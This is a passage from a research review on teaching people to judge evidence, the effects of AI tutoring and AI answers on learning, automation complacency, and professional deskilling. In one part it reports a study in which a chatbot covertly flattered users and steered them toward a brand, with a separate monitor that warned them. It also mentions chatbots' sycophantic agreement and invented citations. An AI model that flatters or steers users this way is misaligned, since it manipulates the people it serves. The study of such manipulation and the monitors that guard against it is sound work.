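Longer courses can teach people to examine the evidence itself. Two field experiments in the Indian state of Bihar show how much length may matter. In one, run in 2019, the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan gave some of the 1,224 participants an hour-long lesson at home on spotting and checking misinformation. About two weeks later, they were no better at identifying false stories than those who had not had the lesson. Supporters of the ruling party who took the lesson became worse at rejecting false stories that favoured their side.

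Badrinathan and other researchers later worked with a state agency to test a four-month school curriculum on health misinformation with about 13,500 pupils from 583 villages. These pupils did become better at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still present four months after the course ended. It also extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. No experiment with AI corrections has produced this kind of far transfer. The pupils were younger than the adults in the first experiment and were learning at school, so the course's length may not be the only reason the two experiments had different results.

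The Ugandan trials of the Informed Health Choices project are closer still to the sports-drink case, because they taught people to judge claims about treatments. Researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools to teach the project's lessons or carry on as usual. The lessons, nine of 80 minutes each, taught children aged about 10 to 12 twelve concepts, including that one person's experience is weak evidence and that a fair test must compare a treatment with something else. A related trial gave parents a podcast about some of the same ideas.

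| Share passing the test | Soon after | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children who had the lessons | 69% | 80% |
| Children in other schools | 27% | 52% |
| Parents who heard the podcast | 71% | 47% |
| Parents in the comparison group | 38% | 40% |

Both groups of children improved over the year, so the 80% is partly due to age or ordinary schooling, but the gap between the groups remained large. The parents' lead shrank from about 33 points to 7 or 8. People can evidently learn these ideas from a podcast well enough to pass a test, but most of the benefit disappears without further practice.

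The lessons and the multiple-choice test came from the same project, and the test covered the concepts the children had studied. The children also knew they were being asked to evaluate a claim, so the test didn't show whether they would have questioned one at home. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that evaluation skill cannot be taught.

### Leaving the page

Someone who knows nothing about a subject may do better by checking the source than by weighing the evidence. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by its appearance, while the fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading.

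Lateral reading, which means checking a source by looking at what other sites say about it, is simple enough to teach in a few lessons. In a study of 499 American high-school students, those who had six 50-minute lessons on it improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. Trials with college students have also found that more students read laterally after instruction.

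A test of people's lateral reading without AI help has to allow web search, because someone who has only a headline cannot use the skill. A chatbot that searches the web compares sources for the user, so she gets the result of lateral reading without doing it herself.

### The playbook experiment

Most inoculation researchers choose which techniques to teach. Guo and colleagues instead used an AI model to label the persuasion strategies in their 214,646 fact-checked claims from 236 organisations and 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups and worked out which tend to appear together. Conspiracy theories, for instance, often came with fabricated information and appeals to fear. They could not learn from this collection how often true news uses the same strategies.

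They then tested a briefing based on this "playbook" with 749 American adults. People in the full version read about the strategies, practised identifying them in three claims, got feedback, and were reminded that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. Others got the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Everyone then rated 20 claims for believability from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and an AI had written the 13 false ones.

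In the main comparison, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full briefing than after no briefing, but the difference was not significant (p = .39). The benefit seemed to depend on how much people already knew about the topic. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 for familiar ones. The accuracy prompt did not significantly help with either, perhaps because a reminder to think about accuracy doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to judge a claim.

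Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people cynical. The full briefing's small effect came from lower belief in false claims. The reminder may have helped preserve belief in true ones. When Guo and colleagues gave the strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, the model rated true claims as less believable and false ones much as before. They did not find the same problem in people.

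This is promising for new rumours, where nobody has the facts yet. But participants took the test straight after the briefing, as in *Beyond Detection*, and reported their familiarity with each topic only after the briefing. Fewer people finished the strategy briefings (85% against 92%), so those who did may have been keener. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people with the full briefing named one of the strategies only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people with no briefing.

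### Inoculation against AI, and by AI

If people can learn to recognise a manipulative headline, they might also learn to recognise when a chatbot is misleading them. Komissarov proposes courses in which students meet AI errors in a controlled setting, such as an invented citation or flattering agreement with a bad idea. The argument is that someone who has been fooled once will be more careful than someone who has only heard that chatbots make mistakes. This resembles the accuracy paradox, except that a teacher makes sure students find out about the error.

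Komissarov has taught such courses with Anthropic's Claude as a speaking co-instructor, and reports that students moved from uncritical trust through frustration to more selective trust. These are informal observations without a comparison group, and Komissarov describes the idea as untested for AI. Few trials have yet had an AI deliver an inoculation and then tested how people judge new claims alone. The closest is the conversation about the Trump shooting, in which people learned some general caution from Gemini along with the facts.

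An early test of warning people about AI in advance was not encouraging. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or steered them towards a brand. Some participants learned about such tactics beforehand. Others got a warning whenever a separate monitoring program detected a tactic.

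Without any help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The advance briefings did not significantly reduce this, but simple warnings at the time lowered it to 53.7%. When the warnings also required a written response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the briefings.

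People rarely noticed the manipulation themselves, and 80% flagged none of it. The warnings therefore seem to have worked without making people better at recognising the tactics. This protection is useful, but it may last only as long as the monitor is running.

### What training has that a correction lacks

The more successful kinds of training give people a named rule, several claims to try it on, feedback on their attempts, and a reason to recall it later. An ordinary AI correction usually only explains one claim.

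| | Named rule | Practice at judging | Feedback on attempts | Return to the rule | Later judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ugandan school lessons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over a term | Better after a year |
| *Bad News* with feedback exercise | Yes | 12 posts | Yes | No | Better after a week |
| *Bad News* alone | Yes | Little | Little | No | Disputed |
| Playbook briefing | Yes | 3 claims | Yes | No | Not tested after a delay |
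| Typical AI correction | Seldom | No | No | Only by chance | No clear gain |

The comparison can't show which feature matters most, because these programmes also differed in their pupils, subjects and tests. Returning to a rule probably has the strongest evidence, since both the booster experiments and the Ugandan trials support it. The evidence for feedback is more mixed.

A chatbot could do all of this. After explaining the drink trial, it could tell the woman to check who took part in a study, describe the trial of the reading app, and wait for her verdict before giving its own. The following week, it could bring up the same rule with a different claim. The Ugandan children spent about an hour on each of twelve concepts. A chatbot that spent five minutes a week on one rule would reach an hour in about three months.

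## Tutoring systems and AI help with practice: when help teaches

A chatbot that gave its users claims to evaluate for practice would be working as a tutor. Researchers have built computer tutors since the 1970s, mostly for mathematics and programming, and most trials of AI help with practice come from those subjects too. In several of the trials, people who got answers from an AI later did worse on their own than people who had worked without help. Explanations, examples and hints had better results, though often only on tests taken minutes later.

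### How a tutoring system works

A typical tutoring system starts from a model of the skill, which lists the mistakes students often make and the small pieces of knowledge a problem requires, such as how to find a common denominator. The student works one step at a time, and the program checks each step against the model. If she asks for help, the first hint might point to the relevant part of the problem, the next might state the rule, and the last gives the answer to that step. As she improves, the program gives less help. She might first see a worked example with only the last step missing, then one with two steps missing, and finally a problem with no steps filled in.

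Many systems also estimate what she knows. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, the program stores a probability P that she has learned each rule. When she gets a step right, it calculates

P(known | right) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

where s is the chance that she slips on a rule she knows and g is the chance that she guesses right on one she doesn't. It then allows for the chance, t, that she learned the rule from the step itself:

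new P = P(known | right) + t[1 − P(known | right)]

Suppose P starts at 0.4, with s at 0.1, g at 0.2 and t at 0.15. One right step raises P to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.95, a common threshold for moving on. A wrong first step would have lowered P to 0.22. These programs usually count a step done with a hint as wrong, so she can't reach the threshold by asking for answers.

An ordinary AI correction provides no data for this formula, because the person being corrected doesn't take a step that could be marked. The woman in the drink trial example only reads why the trial doesn't apply to her and thanks the chatbot.

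Tutoring systems help students learn. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of experiments found that systems that responded to each step raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations over no tutoring, almost as much as human tutors did (0.79). Systems that marked only the final answer raised them by 0.31. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations in 2016 and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations. But the gain averaged 0.73 on tests that developers or teachers had written to match the lessons and only 0.13 on standardised tests, so students mostly improved on the kind of problem they had practised.

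### When to hold back

Even a good tutor has to decide when to help. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on several of these systems, called this the assistance dilemma. Students waste time or give up if they get too little help, and have nothing left to work out if they get too much. The worked-example research shows that novices need more help than experts, but not when a particular student should start working alone.

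Students often click through the hints until the last one gives them the answer. Ryan Baker and colleagues reported in 2004 that students who frequently did this, or who guessed systematically until the program accepted an answer, learned only about two-thirds as much as other students with similar prior knowledge. That comparison was observational, and a student who dislikes mathematics may both click more and learn less. Later work by Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines found that students who paused to think after seeing the final hint did learn from it, in effect treating the answer as a worked example.

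Knowing the risk of relying too much on AI help doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In a chess-training experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge, students who could ask an AI for help at will did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by week 12. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that students understood that overuse would hurt their learning but asked for help anyway when they faced a difficult position. They learned less than students whose help the system rationed. Tests weeks after the training, which few other AI trials have run, still showed a difference.

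### When the AI gives the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, held in a Turkish high school in 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils, divided into three groups, practised problems in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which according to PsyPost covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

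During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than those who had used only books. KQED reports that the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the textbook group. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but it taught pupils no more than working alone did, despite their higher practice grades. It also drew on teachers' material, so we can't be sure that giving hints instead of answers made the difference.

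The same pattern may hold outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that generative AI cut both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the study relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision. The conclusion is convincing only if results on the different kinds of problem would have followed similar trends without chatbots.

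A much shorter exposure can also lower unaided scores. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some of them had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, and they could get it just by typing "answer?" After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

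| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this filter without knowing anything about fractions. The exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. The replication's 6-point gap (p = .019) is the better estimate for fractions, because it screened people with a short test before anyone had AI.

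Some of the remaining gap reflects a loss of effort. If we count only the problems that people attempted, the three gaps fall to roughly 12, 4 and 7 points. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so someone who had just spent ten minutes getting solutions without effort had little reason to start adding fractions. Liu and colleagues regard this loss of persistence as a harm in itself, because people who give up don't learn. But it differs from forgetting how to do fractions, and it might disappear by the next morning, which they didn't test.

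In the replication, the loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. The 61% who said they had mainly done so solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers harmful. The 12% who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, although their practice had been almost the same as the comparison group's. They were presumably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker or less motivated than average, which would explain part of their low score. The pretest showed no significant differences between these groups, but it had only three easy problems.

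### Programmers, consultants and logic puzzles

Studies of adults at work give similar results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution, but they were not significantly faster than the others. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest in debugging, perhaps because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

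Screen recordings showed that twelve of the AI users mostly had the AI write or repair their code. They averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and again people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

People who take an unaided test online may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers switched to another platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to cheat. The Althea study also had no such check on its self-search group, whose scores on new claims looked suspiciously good.

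Consultants seem to have neither gained nor lost any lasting skill from using ChatGPT. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group staff data-science tasks beyond their training. The 487 people in the main analysis had learned to use either ChatGPT or ordinary resources such as Google. The ChatGPT users scored 49, 20 and 18 points higher on the three tasks, but afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions.

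The consultants also became worse than the comparison group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, and more overconfident in it. That may be the more worrying result for someone who relies on a chatbot to check claims. ChatGPT got these tasks wrong on its own, so the consultants had many chances to see it fail. Yet hours of working with it did not give them a realistic idea of its limits, although according to the accuracy paradox described earlier, seeing errors should make people more careful.

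The evidence from logic puzzles is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues. Some could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal the position of one object. People's speed at placing objects correctly rose by 1.95 objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with AI and a larger penalty, and 1.32 with AI and a smaller penalty. We would expect this order if help impairs learning, but the difference between the smaller-penalty group and the group without AI would count as significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < .10). Final accuracy was the same in all three groups.

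Of the 82 people who could have asked for help, 33 never did, which must have diluted any effect. Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by members of the same team, in which heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people while light users did not. Neither pattern proves that independent effort caused the improvement, since more able people may simply need help later.

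### Help that taught

AI help has raised people's later scores in several trials, usually when it gave them something to learn from that they otherwise lacked.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested help with mathematics problems on 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those with no help gained 1.85%. Help written by human tutors was not significantly better or worse than ChatGPT's. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built a physics tutor that led students through problems step by step, using solutions the teachers supplied. Their 194 students learned about twice as much with it as in a well-run class. Both studies tested people straight afterwards.

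People can learn from examples even when they do less work. In experiments on writing cover letters, *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, with less time and fewer keystrokes. In a second experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI, and couldn't edit it, did just as well as those who used the tool. This suggests that people learned from seeing a good example, as the worked-example research would predict.

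Cancer diagnosis is closer to judging evidence because it involves weighing uncertain signs. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help with their first 15 cases then got 87.7% of further cases right without it, compared with 77.8% for people who had worked alone throughout. A reduced version of the AI, which highlighted the nodule and gave a probability of cancer but did not list diagnostic features, still raised accuracy to 82.4%. This is the opposite of the result for fractions, even though the AI in effect gave the answer.

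One possible reason for the difference is the feedback available without AI. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, so the AI had little to add and mostly saved people the trouble of trying. Someone learning to read scans needs many labelled examples, which the AI supplied. Most adults have also already learned fractions and need to put in effort, while novices at diagnosis still need to learn what cancer looks like.

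Other studies found little effect either way. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had people intercept moving targets in a game while an AI suggested the best moves. The help neither harmed nor improved their learning. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest benefit for less educated people, but the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished.

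A more capable model may not teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4, although GPT-4 scores much higher on reasoning tests. Both models are now old, but the result fits the trials above, in which the kind of help mattered more than the AI's capability.

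### The nutrition experiments

The clearest evidence that the same explanation can teach or fail to teach comes from *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022). Participants saw pairs of meals and chose which contained more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third, without help, measured what they had learned.

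Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who rose from 50% to 65% had gained 15 of a possible 50 points, a score of 0.30. (If her score fell, they divided the loss by her starting score.)

In each of three experiments, people received one kind of AI help on some facts and ordinary feedback on others. The ordinary feedback was "Correct" or "Not quite", either alone or with an explanation. The last two columns of the table show how much people learned from each kind of feedback.

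| AI help | Gain while helped | Learning from AI help | Learning from right/wrong only | Learning from right/wrong plus explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. When the AI recommended a meal and explained why, people learned no more than they did from right/wrong feedback. When it gave only the explanation and left them to choose the meal, they learned more than twice as much as from that feedback, and a repeat with new participants confirmed this. To use a fact about avocados, for example, they had to notice which meal contained avocado, a step they could skip when the AI recommended a meal.

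The middle row is harder to explain. These people committed themselves to an answer before the AI said anything, which should have made them think, and yet they didn't learn. With ordinary feedback they also answered first and then read an explanation, and there they learned a good deal. The main difference is that the feedback told them whether they had been right, while the AI offered a recommendation that, for all they knew, might be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to a mark than to optional advice, or more to human experts than to an AI. (Verification Learning Theory assumes a correct explanation from a source other than the AI, so it makes no firm prediction here.)

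This could matter a lot when a chatbot corrects people, because they know it can be wrong. If people learn mainly from explanations they take as settled, the scepticism that protects them from the chatbot's errors may also stop them learning from its explanations.

One reason for caution is that nobody compared the three kinds of AI help within one experiment, although the shared feedback conditions make the comparison reasonable. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read. The AI was also always right. The typical session took about six minutes, so the learning may not have lasted the day. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who don't (0.26).

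Also, what people learned was a fact about food. Applying it to a new meal takes more than memory, but that is closer to remembering a correction than to learning a general rule for weighing evidence. The experiments show how to get people to take in an explanation, but they did not test whether people can learn to do without one.

### Explaining what the person got wrong

Another approach keeps the AI's recommendation but changes the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that if a person would have picked pilates and the AI recommends running, explaining why running is better than pilates is more useful than explaining why the AI chose running. Their system predicts the person's likely choice from other people's answers and explains only where the two options differ.

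In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The AI was correct about 71% of the time.

| Help on the 14 practice cases | Right on the last five, unaided |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
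| Own answer first, then contrast with it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better, by 8 points, than those who had seen ordinary explanations. The gain was small, less than half a case out of five, but it came from new cases with a fallible AI, so it is closer to real use than the nutrition result.

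The comparisons with the group that had no AI help are less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues removed people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of cases right, and the paper describes no such rule for the group without AI. This would leave fewer careless or confused people in the AI groups, although the analysis adjusts for scores on the first five cases. This bias is the reverse of the one in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. The difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations should not be affected, because the same rule applied to both groups.

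For the sports drink, a contrastive correction would begin with the woman's reasoning. She had concluded from a randomised trial that the drink worked, and the chatbot could explain that she was right to value the trial but had overlooked who took part. The chatbot could ask for her reasoning instead of predicting it. Yet people who gave their own answer first did no better here than people whose answer the system had guessed. Asking people to commit to an answer first also failed to teach in the second nutrition experiment and in Trattner's evidence-first design. It may work better when the task is open-ended. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which students who had to generate ideas before consulting an AI gained nothing at the time but improved the most on a later unassisted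 task.

### Questions and planning prompts

Some newer systems try to support people's reasoning without doing it for them. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot for school essays. It labels the claims, premises and rebuttals in a pupil's draft as strong or weak, generates eight questions about the weak points, and picks one to ask. In "Think" mode it follows up on the pupil's reply, and in "Write" mode it helps the pupil plan a revision without supplying any text. It also keeps a record of what the pupil has discussed and changed. The Socratic fact-checking chatbot described earlier instead followed a fixed sequence of steps.

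In a classroom study, 65 secondary-school pupils used either MAIKE or a plainer chatbot with the same interface and language model. MAIKE's users spent more of their conversation on ideas (56% against 44%), and pupils who turned those discussions into revisions tended to improve their essays more. But only about 40% of all pupils improved their scores, and the study was too small to show whether MAIKE itself helped. It also did not test whether pupils argued better in a later essay without a chatbot.

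Favero and colleagues also cite more favourable trials. In one, people were better at spotting logically flawed statements when an AI asked them questions than when it gave them explanations. In another, a question-only assistant helped second-language students use evidence and answer counterarguments better than feedback from teachers and classmates did. Both trials are encouraging because they involve arguments rather than maths, but the first measured how well people did while they had the AI's questions in front of them.

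Kewenig and colleagues tested a different kind of support with 297 workers who each wrote two professional briefs using AI. Before producing a draft, the system prompted some of them to specify their goals and break the task into parts. These workers wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs when the prompts were gone, because they had learned to give the AI clearer instructions. Three days later, they also seemed to remember more about the topics. Everyone still had AI for the second brief, so this is evidence that people can learn to work with AI, which is a separate skill from working without it.

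The workers with the prompts did better work but rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a similar mismatch.

### From fractions to evidence

None of these trials directly estimates how AI corrections affect evaluation skill. The losses in mathematics may overstate the danger, because the comparison groups had a good alternative. Bastani's pupils had textbooks and a classroom, and Liu's participants saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake. The woman with the sports drink has no such alternative, so the novices who learned to diagnose cancer from an AI's labels may be a closer parallel to her than the pupils who avoided their practice problems.

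Another difference makes these successes harder to reproduce in evaluating evidence. A test on fractions contains only fraction problems, so students always know which skill to use. None of the trials above tested whether people notice without prompting that they need a skill.

A tutor also needs a model of the skill. Nearly everyone agrees that a trial in athletes is weak evidence about people who don't exercise, and a program could mark that step as reliably as a step in algebra. But experts who have read the same studies still disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, because they weigh the studies differently. A tutor that marked the user's conclusion on such a question would teach her to agree with the tutor. It could instead mark whether she had looked at how each study was done, considered the best evidence against her view, and claimed no more confidence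 than the evidence supports. Those are steps, and VanLehn's review found that tutors that respond to steps teach more than tutors that mark only the final answer.

People would also have to want a chatbot that withholds its verdict. Pupils expect a lesson to make them work, but most people who ask a chatbot about a sports drink just want to know whether it's any good. The chess students wanted to improve and still asked for more help every month, so such a chatbot may lose its users to one that gives them the answer.

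## Automation at work: complacency, overreliance and lost skill

Most tutoring trials involve people learning something new, whereas research on automation at work involves people who already had a skill and then handed most of the work to a machine. Plant operators, pilots and doctors have done this, and warnings that AI will deskill its users are usually based on their experience. Their experience is a less certain guide to what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about a sports drink, because she may have no trained skill to lose.

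### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial processes that run automatically while a human operator monitors them and takes over in an emergency. The operator no longer gets practice at running the process by hand, yet an emergency demands more skill than normal running because something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice.

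Thinking also takes practice. Operators can easily recall their knowledge of a plant only if they use that knowledge often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. A computer that advises the operator doesn't solve the problem, because someone who follows advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to do the job, it may not be good enough to tell when the computer has made a mistake. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The woman with the sports drink is in much the same position. She asks the chatbot because she can't evaluate the trial herself, but she would have to do so to know whether its answer is right.

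Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on skills that the people monitoring them had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

### Why people stop checking

Complacency is hard to measure because checking less is often sensible. Suppose that a check takes k minutes and always catches an error, that an uncaught error costs L minutes of trouble, and that the aid is wrong on a share e of occasions. Checking is worthwhile only if

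eL > k

If a check takes 5 minutes and an error wastes 100 minutes, people should check an aid that is wrong 10% of the time but not one that is wrong 1% of the time. Skipping the check is complacent only with the first aid, because with the second it saves time on average. Evidence that people check a reliable aid less is therefore not enough to show complacency.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people use a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They caught failures efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and attributed complacency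 to people neglecting the automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. Most people who ask a chatbot about a claim are also doing something else, such as shopping or arguing with a relative.

A missed failure isn't conclusive either, since a person can look at a gauge and misread it. Recording what people look up is more direct. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They compared the information people consulted with what was needed to verify each diagnosis. People often checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least.

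The researchers also varied the training. Some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses while they learned to use it, and others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group checked the aid more, which Trattner cites in support of Verification Learning Theory. The experiment was small, and it measured how much people checked the aid, not their skill without it. But the result fits the finding that briefing people about a chatbot's manipulative tactics gave them little protection.

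It also helps explain why people can become complacent about an aid that is quite often wrong. Someone who checks 20 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.95²⁰). She could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Once she stops, she won't notice if the chatbot is less reliable on a new topic.

### What trained people lose

Physical and mental skills seem to fade at different rates. Trattner notes that the skills most at risk in an automated cockpit are cognitive ones, such as navigation and recalling procedures. The evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's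 position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

This suggests that evaluation skill could be vulnerable, because judging evidence resembles navigation more than steering. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map.

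Pilots in the study whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the cognitive tasks. Following what the automation is doing may help pilots keep their skill, but better navigators may also find it easier to pay attention. If attention does preserve skill, someone who reads a chatbot's reasoning critically may lose less skill than someone who reads only its conclusion.

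The type of help probably matters too. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation, classifying each system by the stage of the task it took over: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. More automation generally improved performance while it worked and made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely to appear when a system went beyond interpreting information to choosing the action.

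For a chatbot, the corresponding line is probably where it goes from finding and explaining evidence to giving a verdict. The nutrition experiments fit this, since people learned from an AI's explanation when the AI left the choice to them but not when it recommended a meal. Trattner's evidence-first AI and the exploratory version of Althea didn't test the idea, because people could get a verdict from either one. However, Onnasch and colleagues mostly analysed what happened when automation failed during a session, so their results are more about reliance than lasting loss of skill.

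### The colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the centres used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it with those from the three months after.

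| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Trattner points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

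Several things might have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. The patients may also have differed. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, not the share of adenomas that the doctor finds, so it falls if fewer patients have any. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not know how many adenomas the doctors had missed.

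The bottom row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI also found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. AI of this kind usually raises detection. A change in patients or workload would explain both lower figures more simply, though the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

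Hospitals that did not introduce AI would have provided a useful comparison. If their detection rate had also fallen by 4 points over the same six months, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to the AI. If it had stayed level, the case for deskilling would be much stronger. Introducing the AI at different hospitals in a random order would be better still.

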